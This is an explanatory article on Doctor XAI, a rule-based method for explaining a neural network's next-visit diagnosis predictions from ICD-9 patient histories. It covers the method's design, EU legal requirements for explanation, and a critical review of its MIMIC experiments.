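# Dino Pedreschi and Doctor XAI: explaining clinical predictions from patient histories

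## Why should a prediction about a patient be explained?

Doctor XAI is a method for explaining why a model predicts certain diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit. Cecilia Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Dino Pedreschi introduced it in *Doctor XAI* (2020), a paper for the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. "XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. The method is meant for black boxes, models whose route from input to output people cannot follow. It creates artificial patients similar to the real one, checks what the model predicts for them, and explains the original prediction with a short rule.

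Pedreschi is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, where Doctor XAI is part of a longer line of work. In 2018 he and five colleagues, with Riccardo Guidotti as first author, published a survey of methods for explaining black boxes. The same six researchers also proposed a way to extract a rule that explains a single decision. The first medical application came in 2019, when Panigutti, Guidotti and colleagues introduced MARLENA in *Explaining Multi-Label Black-Box Classifiers for Health Applications*. MARLENA extends the idea to predictions that assign several labels at once, which diagnoses need because a patient can have both diabetes and hypertension. In one example, a patient in their sixties has a body mass index above 36.2, high blood sugar, raised insulin and high blood pressure. The rule links these conditions to the predicted diagnoses of diabetes, hypertension and hypothyroidism.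 MARLENA works on flat tables and does not use the order of events in a patient's history. Doctor XAI adds the order of visits and a map of how diseases relate.

### Records, codes and a model of the next visit

An electronic health record is the digital version of a patient's file. Doctor XAI uses only the diagnoses in it, which are recorded as ICD-9 codes, from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay and use them to bill for care, so the codes may not match everything that was wrong with the patient.

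The codes form a tree that runs from general conditions to specific ones. The digits before the dot name a broad condition, and the digits after it narrow that condition. For example, 276 covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance, 276.2 is acidosis, and 276.4 is a mixed acid-base disorder. Computer scientists call a structured, machine-readable map of a field's concepts an ontology, and the ICD-9 tree is a simple one in which every link means "is a kind of". Without the tree, the codes are just different labels, and Panigutti and colleagues point out that comparing labels alone puts a patient with a broken hand as far from one with a broken wrist as from one with food poisoning.

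A patient history is the list of a person's visits in order, and each visit is itself a list of codes. The paper gives this example of a patient with three visits:

`[ [433.10, 453.81], [453.81], [453.81, 788.5, 790.01] ]`

Code 433.10 (a narrowed or blocked carotid artery) appears only at the first of the three visits. Code 453.81 (a clot in the superficial veins of the arm) appears at all three, and two new conditions are recorded at the last.

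Doctor AI, the model that Doctor XAI aims to explain, takes histories of this kind as input. Edward Choi and colleagues published it in 2016. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a numerical summary from each step to the next. For each visit, the network receives a long row of zeros and ones, with one position for every possible code. It compresses that row, updates its summary of the patient so far, and scores the diagnoses that might come next. The full model also predicts when the next visit will happen and which medications doctors will order, but Doctor XAI deals only with the diagnoses.

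Choi's team trained Doctor AI on the records of about 260,000 patients of the Sutter Health Palo Alto Medical Foundation in California. Its 30 highest-ranked predictions included roughly 79% of the diagnoses recorded at the next visit. The copy that Panigutti and colleagues trained on a smaller public dataset did less well. They chose Doctor AI because its source code was available and its results were easy to reproduce, not because hospitals relied on it. Nothing in Doctor XAI is specific to Doctor AI.

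### What an explanation might catch

A model of this kind could be part of a clinical decision support system, software that gives healthcare workers predictions, alerts or suggestions about a patient. Panigutti and colleagues argue that the lack of interpretability keeps such models out of hospitals. Their first concern is bias hidden in the data.

The standard example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 trained a model to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. Panigutti (2022), in the doctoral thesis *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, recounts that the model rated patients with asthma as being at low risk of dying. Doctors tend to treat pneumonia more intensively in people with asthma, but the dataset held no information about treatment, so the model attributed the benefit of that care to the asthma. A hospital that used the model's scores to decide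 who could safely go home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in the historical data did die less often.

Caruana's team found the error because they had built a model whose workings they could inspect directly, so the example supports explanation but does not quite support explaining black boxes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth because careful work on the data usually lets a simple model match a complex one. Panigutti agrees that a transparent model is always the ideal, but she defends after-the-fact explanation in two cases where she thinks that ideal is out of reach. The first is prediction with many possible labels, such as next-visit diagnoses, where transparent models have trouble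 competing. The second is proprietary software, which a hospital can buy but cannot rebuild as something simpler. The second case seems stronger, since better modelling could make transparent models more competitive but would not give the hospital access to the vendor's code.

Panigutti and colleagues also worry about adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err. At best, an explanation lets a doctor notice that a prediction depends on a code that should not be in the record, without making the model harder to fool.

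They also expect that healthcare professionals would trust and use the technology more if they understood the reasoning behind its predictions. That goal needs qualification, because more trust in a wrong prediction is harmful, and the group later ran an experiment with healthcare workers on this question. The thesis has a better version of the argument. A doctor who meets an unexpected finding normally works through the possible causes and rules them out one by one, but a prediction without an explanation offers no causes to examine. Some machine learning researchers object that doctors are black boxes too, since no physician can list every factor behind a diagnosis. Panigutti replies that doctors still have an ethical duty to explain their decisions to patients and to answer for the bad ones.

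Panigutti and colleagues name doctors as the intended users. They write that, ideally, a doctor who understands the system would make better decisions than either the doctor or the system alone, and patients would receive better care. This is their belief about how the method would be used, and they did not test it with doctors or patients in the 2020 paper.

### What European law requires

The last reason Pedreschi and his co-authors gave was legal. They stated firmly that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had made explanation a requirement. The article itself is less clear. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, but it allows exceptions. Where the exception is a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain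 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

That list does not include an explanation. Explanation appears in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandè, whose 2017 article Panigutti and colleagues cite, argued that the regulation contains a right to "legibility". On the narrower reading, legislators deliberately left explanation out of the binding article, and a general description of the system would be enough. Comandè, a legal scholar, supervised Panigutti's thesis jointly with Pedreschi. The thesis is worded more cautiously than the 2020 paper, stating only that "it has been argued" that Article 22 creates such a right.

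An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the company had told her little more than that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what explanation methods measure by altering an input and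 observing the output. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

So the Doctor XAI paper was broadly right that EU law contains a right to explanation, though the court located it in Article 15, on access to one's own data, which the paper cites only in a footnote. The right may not reach far into hospitals, because it covers solely automated decisions, and a decision that a doctor makes after reading a prediction is not obviously one. An earlier credit-scoring judgment, SCHUFA, narrows this exception. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score already counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore apply to a clinic that followed its software almost every time, but both cases concerned credit. Article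 22 also largely forbids solely automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or a law provides for them on grounds of substantial public interest. The right to explanation belongs to the patient, whereas Doctor XAI is written for doctors, so a rule made of ICD-9 codes and numerical thresholds would need translating to meet the GDPR's plain-language requirement.

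The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also contains a right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision made using an AI system can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

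The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the Act treats AI as high-risk under Annex I when it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, and that this includes the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, decision support among them. Article 86 applies to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a program like Doctor AI merely because it is medical-device software. It does cover emergency patient triage, which Annex III lists by name. For other medical-device software, the Act gives manufacturers duties covering risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. These duties favour software that a clinician can understand and overrule, but they do not entitle a patient to an explanation of a particular prediction.

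The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Parliament had wanted to move all such products to their own sectoral laws, but according to Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text did this only for machinery. Article 86 was not postponed. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, notes that the amendment keeps the dates of obligations it does not specifically address, which would mean that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk under Annex III start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

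The AI Act's application to medical devices may change again. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device regulations the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying those regulations.

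### Earlier tools and their limits

In 2020, one way to explain a prediction was to look at the model's attention weights. Many networks that process sequences assign such a weight to each part of the input, and researchers had presented these weights as a guide to which visits or codes mattered. Panigutti and colleagues decided against using them because several studies from 2019 had found that they could be inconsistent as explanations. Reading the weights also requires access to the model's internal values, which a hospital using a vendor's product would not have.

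LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, avoids that requirement. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It explains a single prediction rather than the whole model, which makes the explanation local. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. The method relies on the idea that even a complicated boundary between two outcomes is close to a simple one near a single case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, as one might divide a team's winnings among its players.

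According to Panigutti and colleagues, these tools suit hospital data badly for three reasons. First, neither tool can take a sequence of visits directly, and flattening a history into a list of codes loses the difference between a kidney problem last month and one five years ago. Second, the usual random alterations ignore the relations between codes, so they can delete one acid-base disorder and leave a closely related one in place, which reveals little about whether acid-base disorders affect the model's prediction. Third, the output is a set of diagnoses, and Panigutti and colleagues had already said in the 2019 paper that LIME could not explain multi-label black boxes.

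That last objection is a little too strong. A user could run LIME once for each predicted diagnosis, although a doctor would then have to read ten lists of weights where a single rule might do. The objections about order and coding are more serious, but they remain arguments about design, because the 2020 experiments compared Doctor XAI with reduced versions of itself, not with LIME or SHAP.

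## How does Doctor XAI turn a patient history into a rule?

Doctor XAI explains a prediction by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to copy the black box for patients like the one in question. The idea comes from LIME, but LIME fits a linear model, while Doctor XAI trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. The tests that lead to any one prediction form a rule that a person can follow.

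Doctor XAI first searches a dataset for the k patients whose histories are closest to the patient's, called the real neighbours. It deletes diagnoses from their histories to create artificial patients, called synthetic neighbours, and the black box predicts each one's next visit. Doctor XAI then converts each synthetic history into a row of numbers and trains a decision tree to reproduce the black box's predictions from those numbers. Finally, it runs the real patient's numbers through the tree and reports the tests along that path as the rule.

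In the 2020 experiments, Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI on histories of ICD-9 codes to predict 272 broader disease groups. They explained the ten groups that it ranked highest for each patient. A rule therefore has specific codes in its conditions and a list of broad groups in its conclusion.

### Why it alters the neighbours and not the patient

Doctor XAI starts from other patients' histories because the model's predictions for them are more likely to differ. LIME instead alters the case being explained, which can fail when that case is far from any point where the model would change its prediction. For example, if a patient has a long record of heart disease, a model may still predict heart failure no matter which few codes someone deletes. The altered copies would then all have the same label, so a decision tree trained on them could not learn what separates one prediction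 from another.

In her thesis, Panigutti describes two competing requirements for the synthetic neighbours. They must be close enough to the patient for a simple tree to copy the black box, but their predictions must vary enough to show where the black box changes its output. *Towards Transparent Healthcare* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) describes LORE, an earlier rule-based method from the Pisa group that uses a genetic algorithm to generate its artificial cases. That algorithm explicitly favours a mix of outcomes, whereas Doctor XAI has no such mechanism and relies on the natural variety among real patients.

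Ten similar patients can all receive the same prediction, so the 2020 paper goes too far in stating that this choice ensures a mix of labels. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues extended the method in 2023 in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. In their tests on single diagnoses, they raised k whenever the predictions were all the same. A higher k includes people who are less similar to the patient, so the tree has to copy a wider and more complicated range of the model's behaviour. In a sparse dataset, even the ten nearest people may not be very similar to the patient.

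Doctor XAI generates synthetic neighbours because the ten real ones would make a small training set for the tree. The synthetic neighbours provide more examples similar to the real ones. Ideally they would follow the true distribution of patients like the one whose prediction is being explained, but that distribution is unknown, and Panigutti and colleagues call generating meaningful synthetic patients an open question.

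Doctor XAI also needs a collection of patient histories because it starts from neighbours. A hospital examining a vendor's product can use its own records, but a patient who has only the software's output cannot run the method.

### How it measures closeness

Doctor XAI chooses neighbours by comparing only patient histories and does not use the black box's predictions for them. In earlier work on MARLENA, Panigutti and her co-authors expected that choosing neighbours with similar predictions as well as similar features would improve explanations, but their experiments showed no clear benefit.

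The comparison of two histories has three layers, and it starts with single codes. Panigutti and colleagues use the Wu-Palmer similarity, which measures how far down the ICD-9 tree two codes share a path:

`WuP(a, b) = 2 × d(L, R) / ( d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, R) )`

Here L is the lowest category that contains both codes, R is the root of the tree, and d is the number of steps between two points. In the published tree, code 276.1 is under 276, then the range 270–279, then 240–279, then the root. Codes 276.1 and 276.2 are each one step below their lowest shared category, 276, which is three steps below the root. Their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6), or 0.75. The lowest category shared by code 276.2 and the diabetes category 250 is 240–279, one step below the root, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 2 + 2), or about 0.29. Two codes that share only the root, such as 276.2 and the oesophageal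 code 530.1, have a similarity of 0.

The next layer compares visits with a weighted Levenshtein distance. The ordinary version counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Doctor XAI applies it to lists of codes. Inserting or deleting a code adds 1 to the distance, and swapping one code for another adds 1 minus their similarity. Swapping 276.1 for 276.2 therefore adds 0.25, while swapping 276.2 for 530.1 adds 1. The shortest way to turn the visit [276.1, 530.1] into [276.2] is to swap 276.1 for 276.2 and delete 530.1, for a distance of 1.25.

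The Levenshtein distance was designed for words, where order matters, but Panigutti and colleagues write in the 2023 article that the order of codes within a visit "is of no importance". The visits [276.2, 530.1] and [530.1, 276.2] contain the same diagnoses, yet the distance between them is 2, the same as between two-code visits with no codes in common. Sorting the codes first would reduce it to 0. The published formulas include no sorting step, so the quality of the neighbours may depend on how the software prepares each list.

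The number of codes in each visit also affects the distance. A visit with 20 codes is at least 15 away from a visit with five, however closely the conditions match, because 15 codes are left unmatched. Two patients can therefore be far apart partly because one hospital stay was documented more thoroughly than the other.

Doctor XAI compares whole histories using dynamic time warping, a technique for matching sequences that unfold at different speeds. It pairs the visits of two patients in order, can pair one visit with several, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose one patient has the visits [276.2], [276.2], [530.1] and another has [276.2], [530.1]. Both of the first patient's acidosis visits (276.2) pair with the second patient's only one, and the distance between the patients is 0. This makes histories of different lengths comparable, but it also hides repetition,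 which might affect a black box's prediction.

For data without an ontology, Doctor XAI can use the Jaccard distance, which depends only on the share of codes that two visits have in common. Codes 276.1 and 276.2 then count as entirely different.

### How it makes synthetic neighbours

Once it has the real neighbours, Doctor XAI masks parts of their histories, which means deleting codes. Panigutti and colleagues also considered replacing codes with related ones, but they chose deletion to limit the noise in the tree's training data. The software picks one code at random from a neighbour's history and then removes every code with the same digits before the dot. The paper gives this neighbour as an example:

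`[ [276.1, 276.2], [276.4, 530.1], [507, 530], [276.2, 530.19] ]`

If the random pick is 276.4, all the codes under 276 disappear from all four visits:

`[ [], [530.1], [507, 530], [530.19] ]`

The result is the same patient history without any recorded disorder of fluid, electrolyte or acid-base balance. If this changes the black box's prediction, the original prediction depended on that general condition.

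The history contains seven different codes. Keeping or deleting each one separately would allow 2⁷, or 128, versions, most of which would not cleanly separate one condition from another. Grouping the codes by their first digits leaves three groups (276, 507 and 530) and 2³, or 8, versions, including the unaltered history and one with no diagnoses. The software picks a code at random and removes its whole group. A single pick can therefore produce only three of the eight versions, and removing more than one group takes repeated picks. Because the software picks among codes rather than groups, it removes group 276 at least three times as often as group 507.

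Panigutti and colleagues argue that masking by group gives more realistic patients because it respects the relations between codes, which is partly true. A person without any acid-base disorder is easier to imagine than one who lacks only code 276.2, but a hospital stay with no diagnoses, like the first visit above, is not realistic either.

Group masking also has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Within the altered versions of one neighbour, codes 276.1, 276.2 and 276.4 are always all present or all absent, so no version shows what the black box would predict if only 276.2 were missing. The tree can separate these codes only through differences between the real neighbours, such as one having 276.2 without 276.4. With ten neighbours, there may be few or no such differences. The rule may then contain 276.2 when the black box was responding to 276.4. Unless someone has checked the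 related codes one at a time, a doctor would do better to read a code in a rule as referring to its whole group.

For data without an ontology, Panigutti and colleagues offer an alternative they call normal perturbation, which works on numbers instead of visits. It first converts each real neighbour's history into one number per code, with higher numbers for codes that appeared more recently. For each code, it takes the mean and standard deviation of these numbers across the neighbours and draws a new value from a normal distribution. It draws each value separately, so it treats even related codes, such as acidosis and a mixed acid-base disorder, as independent. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, and in 2023 they added that LIME makes the same one on tabular data.

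The draws can also produce timings that none of the neighbours had. Suppose three of ten neighbours have a code at their last visit only, which scores 0.5, and the other seven never have it. The mean score is 0.15, and a draw of 0.15 translates into a code that appeared two visits before the last one.

Both kinds of alteration are random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different rules. Panigutti acknowledges in her thesis that this matters in healthcare. She suggests generating several sets of synthetic neighbours and merging the resulting explanations, which would take much longer.

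### How visits become numbers

The black box needs a sequence of visits, but a decision tree needs a table with one row per patient and one column per code. Panigutti and colleagues found no readable model that could handle sequences and several labels together, so they designed a way to flatten a history without losing the order of visits. Each code gets 0.5 if it appears at the last visit, 0.25 if it appears at the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on, and the encoding adds these up. For code c in a history P with n visits:

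`EN(c, P) = the sum, over every visit i that contains c, of 1 / 2^(n − i + 1)`

A code seen at the first and last of three visits scores 0.125 + 0.5, or 0.625. A code seen at all three scores 0.875, and a code that never appears scores 0. For a history of known length, each score corresponds to exactly one pattern of visits, because each binary digit of the score stands for one visit.

The halving gives recent visits the most weight. A code that appears only at the last visit scores 0.5, more than one that appears at every visit except the last, even in a very long history. A single test in the tree can therefore check whether a diagnosis is recent, but counting how often it occurred takes several tests. The score halves with each visit, however much time has passed, so a gap of a week and a gap of five years are encoded the same way. The version of Doctor AI described in the 2023 article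 did not receive the time between visits, so the encoding discards no timing information that the model used. If a model did receive those times, the rule could not express the effect of a long gap.

Masking leaves the visits intact, so Doctor XAI can send the synthetic neighbours straight to the black box and flatten them afterwards. Normal perturbation produces numbers, which someone has to turn back into visits before the black box can label them. The published decoding rule starts with the score X, a threshold t of 0.5 and a maximum number of visits l, which is the average for the real neighbours. It works backwards from the last visit:

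- If X is 0 or l is 0, stop.
- If X > t, put the code in this visit and continue with X − t.
- Otherwise, leave the code out of this visit and continue with X.

After each visit, t halves and l falls by 1. The limit l is needed because a random draw nearly always leaves a small remainder, which would otherwise place the code in earlier and earlier visits.

The strict inequality in this rule is a mistake. For example, a code might have a score of 0.625 over three visits. The rule assigns the code to the last visit because 0.625 is greater than 0.5, which leaves 0.125. It doesn't assign the code to the middle visit because 0.125 is less than 0.25. It also omits the code from the first visit, although the patient had it then, because 0.125 is not greater than 0.125. Using "greater than or equal to" would restore the code at the first visit and recover the original pattern. Panigutti and colleagues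 printed the same strict rule in 2023.

The mistake may be in the paper but not in the software. Even if the software contains it, the full version of Doctor XAI is unaffected, because masking needs no decoding. Normal perturbation would rarely be affected either, since a random draw almost never lands exactly on a threshold. The exception is a code with the same score in every real neighbour, because its standard deviation is 0 and every draw equals the mean. If all the neighbours had a code at their last visit only, the strict rule would move it from that visit to the two before it. This would put the non-ontological version at a disadvantage on the codes that the neighbours share.

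### How to read the rule

Each end point of the multi-label tree holds a set of predicted disease groups, so one path can explain all ten. The rule joins every test on the patient's path with "and". Its conclusion is the tree's prediction for the patient, so the rule explains the black box only if the black box makes the same prediction. Panigutti prefers rules to lists of weights because a person can reason with an if-then statement.

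In a 2023 example from Panigutti and colleagues, the model predicts a heart attack and the rule has three conditions. The code for a past coronary angioplasty, a procedure that widens a narrowed heart artery, has a value of 0.75, above its threshold of 0.3125. Coronary atherosclerosis also has a value of 0.75, above its threshold of 0.375, and nerve damage from diabetes has a value of 0, below its threshold of 0.34375. The patient has never had this last diagnosis, but it can appear in the rule because some of the synthetic neighbours had it. The condition reflects how the tree separated those neighbours and does not mean that diabetic nerve damage protects the heart.

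To turn such rules into sentences, the 2023 version loosens each threshold to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The angioplasty condition, "greater than 0.3125", becomes "at least 0.25", which the software describes as a diagnosis made at least once in the last two visits. The sentence is easier to read but less accurate, because a patient with the code only at the second-to-last visit scores 0.25, which fits the sentence but does not meet the tree's original condition.

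The example in the 2020 paper has no such rounding. It uses ten real neighbours to explain the ten disease groups that Doctor AI predicted for a patient with four visits. The rule lists its conditions in order of how much they help separate the predictions, and the first concerns code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure. The patient's value is 0.25, so the code appeared only at the third visit. The tree's threshold is 0.12, and the nearest score the encoding can produce is 0.125, which stands for the second visit. Panigutti and colleagues read the condition as requiring 584.5 at least once in the last three visits.

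For a patient with four visits, that reading is exact if the threshold really is 0.12. A code seen only at the second visit scores 0.125 and passes, while a code seen only at the first scores 0.0625 and fails. But decision trees often place a threshold halfway between two values in their data. Halfway between 0 and 0.25 is 0.125, which some software prints as 0.12. With that threshold, a code seen only at the second visit would fail, and the test would be closer to "in the last two visits". The 2023 wording would lose the timing, because it would lower the threshold to 0 and report only that the condition "was diagnosed at least once".

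## How closely do the rules match the model?

A rule from Doctor XAI explains a prediction only if the decision tree behind it behaves like the black box. Panigutti and colleagues tested this in 2020 on MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Only 7,499 of them had at least two visits, which next-visit prediction requires. The team trained Doctor AI on about 70% of this group, then explained its predictions for 1,000 randomly chosen patients.

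The 7,499 patients averaged 2.65 visits, so at least a third had exactly two. The experiment was therefore a weak test of how Doctor XAI handles long histories.

### What the 2020 experiment measured

Fidelity is how well the tree reproduces the black box's predictions for synthetic neighbours held back from its training. Panigutti and colleagues calculated it as an F1 score:

`F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + extra + missed)`

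Here "shared" counts the disease groups that both models predict, "extra" those that only the tree predicts, and "missed" those that only the black box predicts. The team added up these counts across all held-out patients and groups before dividing. If both models predict ten groups per patient, fidelity is the share of predicted groups that match, so 0.9 means about nine in ten.

Hit compares the two models' predictions for the real patient. Rule length is the number of conditions in the rule.

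The team compared three versions of the method. The full version uses the ICD-9 tree both to choose the real neighbours and to mask their diagnoses. The non-ontological version chooses neighbours by the codes they share and alters them with random draws (the normal perturbation). A mixed version chooses neighbours with the ICD-9 tree but alters them with random draws. Comparing the mixed version with the full one should isolate the effect of masking, and comparing it with the non-ontological one should isolate the effect of choosing neighbours by disease similarity.

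For each version, the team trained one decision tree on the real neighbours and another on synthetic ones. The mean fidelities were:

| Version | Training patients | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Real | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Full | Synthetic | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | Real | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mixed | Synthetic | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Non-ontological | Real | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
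| Non-ontological | Synthetic | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

With synthetic training patients, the full version scored highest at every k, though by only 0.01 at k = 50. Choosing neighbours by disease similarity did not help consistently, since the mixed version beat the non-ontological one only at k = 30.

Panigutti and colleagues write that synthetic neighbours raise fidelity at all values of k. But in their table, fidelity falls at k = 30, from 0.67 to 0.62 in the mixed version and from 0.69 to 0.47 in the non-ontological one. They were describing box plots, which normally show medians, so a minority of very poor trees might explain the discrepancy.

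Other numbers in the table are hard to believe. In the full and mixed versions, the trees trained on real neighbours drop to 0.12 and 0.10 at k = 50, while the equivalent non-ontological tree hardly changes. Adding twenty neighbours should not have such a large effect. The paper does not explain the drop, and a software fault seems at least as likely as a real effect.

### Whether the comparison is fair

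Each version's trees appear to have been tested on the kind of synthetic patient that version generates. The table contains good evidence of this. The full and mixed versions use the same real neighbours, so the trees trained on those neighbours should be nearly identical. Yet at k = 10 these trees score 0.81 in the full version and 0.70 in the mixed one. The most likely reason is that masked patients are easier to predict than randomly drawn ones. With synthetic training, the full version scores 0.16 higher than the mixed one, but it already scores 0.11 higher when the trees are trained on real neighbours, where masking plays no part in the training.

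Masking may also produce duplicate synthetic patients. An average patient in the dataset has 2.65 visits with about 13 codes each, or about 35 recorded diagnoses. One round of masking can therefore turn ten such neighbours into at most about 350 different synthetic patients, and fewer when diagnoses share a group. If the software generated more than 350, some held-out patients would be exact copies of training patients. The paper does not state how many patients the software generated or whether the team removed duplicates.

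A fairer test would evaluate every decision tree on the same synthetic patients. It would also include a version that deletes codes at random without using the ICD-9 ontology. Besides using the ontology, masking keeps most of a real history intact, unlike the random draws, and that alone might explain its higher fidelity.

### Why hit is almost always near 1

Trees trained on synthetic neighbours had a mean hit of 0.98 to 1.00 in every version. This sounds almost perfect, but the measure is generous. Hit gives credit for every one of the 272 disease groups on which the two models agree, including the roughly 260 that neither predicts:

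`hit = 1 − (groups on which the models disagree) / 272`

If the tree predicts ten groups and all ten are wrong, it disagrees with the black box on those ten and on the ten it should have predicted. Its hit is then 1 − 20/272, or about 0.93. A tree that predicted nothing would do better, at 1 − 10/272, or about 0.96. The doubtful trees at k = 50, with fidelities of 0.12 and 0.10, had a mean hit of 0.93.

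On this scale, a hit of 0.98 means about five disagreements, or two to three wrong groups out of ten. The full version's 1.00 means fewer than one wrong group on average, even allowing for rounding. However, the paper does not mention excluding the patient from the search for neighbours. A patient's history is at distance 0 from itself, so the search could return the patient as their own nearest neighbour. The tree would then have trained on the case it was supposed to predict, which might be why trees trained on only ten real neighbours also scored 1.00.

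### How good was the model being explained?

Doctor AI itself did poorly on this dataset. Panigutti and colleagues measured recall, the share of the next visit's diagnoses that appear among the model's highest-ranked predictions. They compared it with a baseline that predicts the diagnoses seen most often at earlier visits. For the top ten predictions, which are the ones Doctor XAI explained, Doctor AI's recall was 0.350 and the baseline's was 0.383. Doctor AI did better than the baseline over the top 20 (0.521 against 0.473) and the top 30 (0.631 against 0.491).

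The team replied that good predictions were not their goal, because they treated the black box's output as the correct answer for the tree. That is a sound defence of the fidelity scores, which measure how closely the tree copies the black box, not medical accuracy. But the case for the application is weaker, because a doctor could follow the baseline without any explanation method, and the baseline was more accurate for these ten predictions.

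### The second test, on MIMIC-IV

In 2023 Panigutti and colleagues repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database with 43,697 eligible patients and an average of 3.76 admissions each. They explained predictions for 1,000 patients with common heart conditions. Doctor AI's recall rose to 0.48 for the top ten, 0.62 for the top 20 and 0.70 for the top 30. The original Doctor AI results were clearly higher, at 0.64, 0.74 and 0.80, although the team described the new results as in line with them. The team did not report the simple baseline this time.

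The full version's mean fidelity was 0.90 at k = 10, 0.88 at k = 20 and 0.86 at k = 30. The non-ontological version scored 0.80, 0.79 and 0.77, although the significance test implies that the last figure should be 0.79. Synthetic neighbours helped at every k this time, and no score was close to the earlier 0.47. Hit was 1 throughout. Rules grew longer with k in the 2020 experiment, but this time their length in the full version did not differ significantly across values of k (p = 0.13).

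These results are more orderly, but they do not resolve the fairness problem. At k = 10, synthetic training raised fidelity from 0.83 to 0.90 with the ontology and from 0.73 to 0.80 without it, a gain of 0.07 each. The ontology's full 0.10 lead was already present in the trees trained on real neighbours. That lead might come from better neighbours or easier test patients, and the 2020 figures suggest the latter. The 2023 experiment had no mixed version that could help distinguish between these explanations. It also used the same hospital and black box, so it does not show how the method would perform elsewhere.

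The team also tested yes-or-no predictions, using 33 patients for whom Doctor AI predicted a heart attack and about 120 for whom it predicted pulmonary heart disease. They plotted the fidelities without giving averages, and reported the same pattern as before. They measured fidelity as plain accuracy, which can overstate how well a tree matches the black box. If the black box predicts a heart attack for 90% of the synthetic neighbours, a tree that always predicts a heart attack scores 0.9 without learning anything about the patient.

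### Is a close copy good enough?

Even a fidelity of 0.9 would not satisfy Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that "explanations must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell when it is wrong, so they cannot fully trust it or the black box.

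Doctor XAI's users can partly guard against a mismatch by running the real patient through both models and discarding the rule if the predictions differ. But the two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

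Doctor XAI can make the same mistake with related ICD-9 codes because masking removes them together, and neither fidelity nor hit would reveal it. The 2020 paper does not report a more direct test, which would be to delete the codes named in the rule from the patient's own history and check whether the black box's prediction changes.

Rudin's solution is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions. Panigutti's reply about predictions with many labels is reasonable in general, but her team's results don't support it well, because the simple baseline did so well.

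Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object on different grounds in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, arguing that current methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when doctors use them for decisions about individual patients. They prefer rigorous validation, on data like the model's own and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should help people audit and monitor AI systems.

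*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that people find it hard not to read explanations as statements about causes. A doctor might then accept a bad model because its explanation sounds right, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge.

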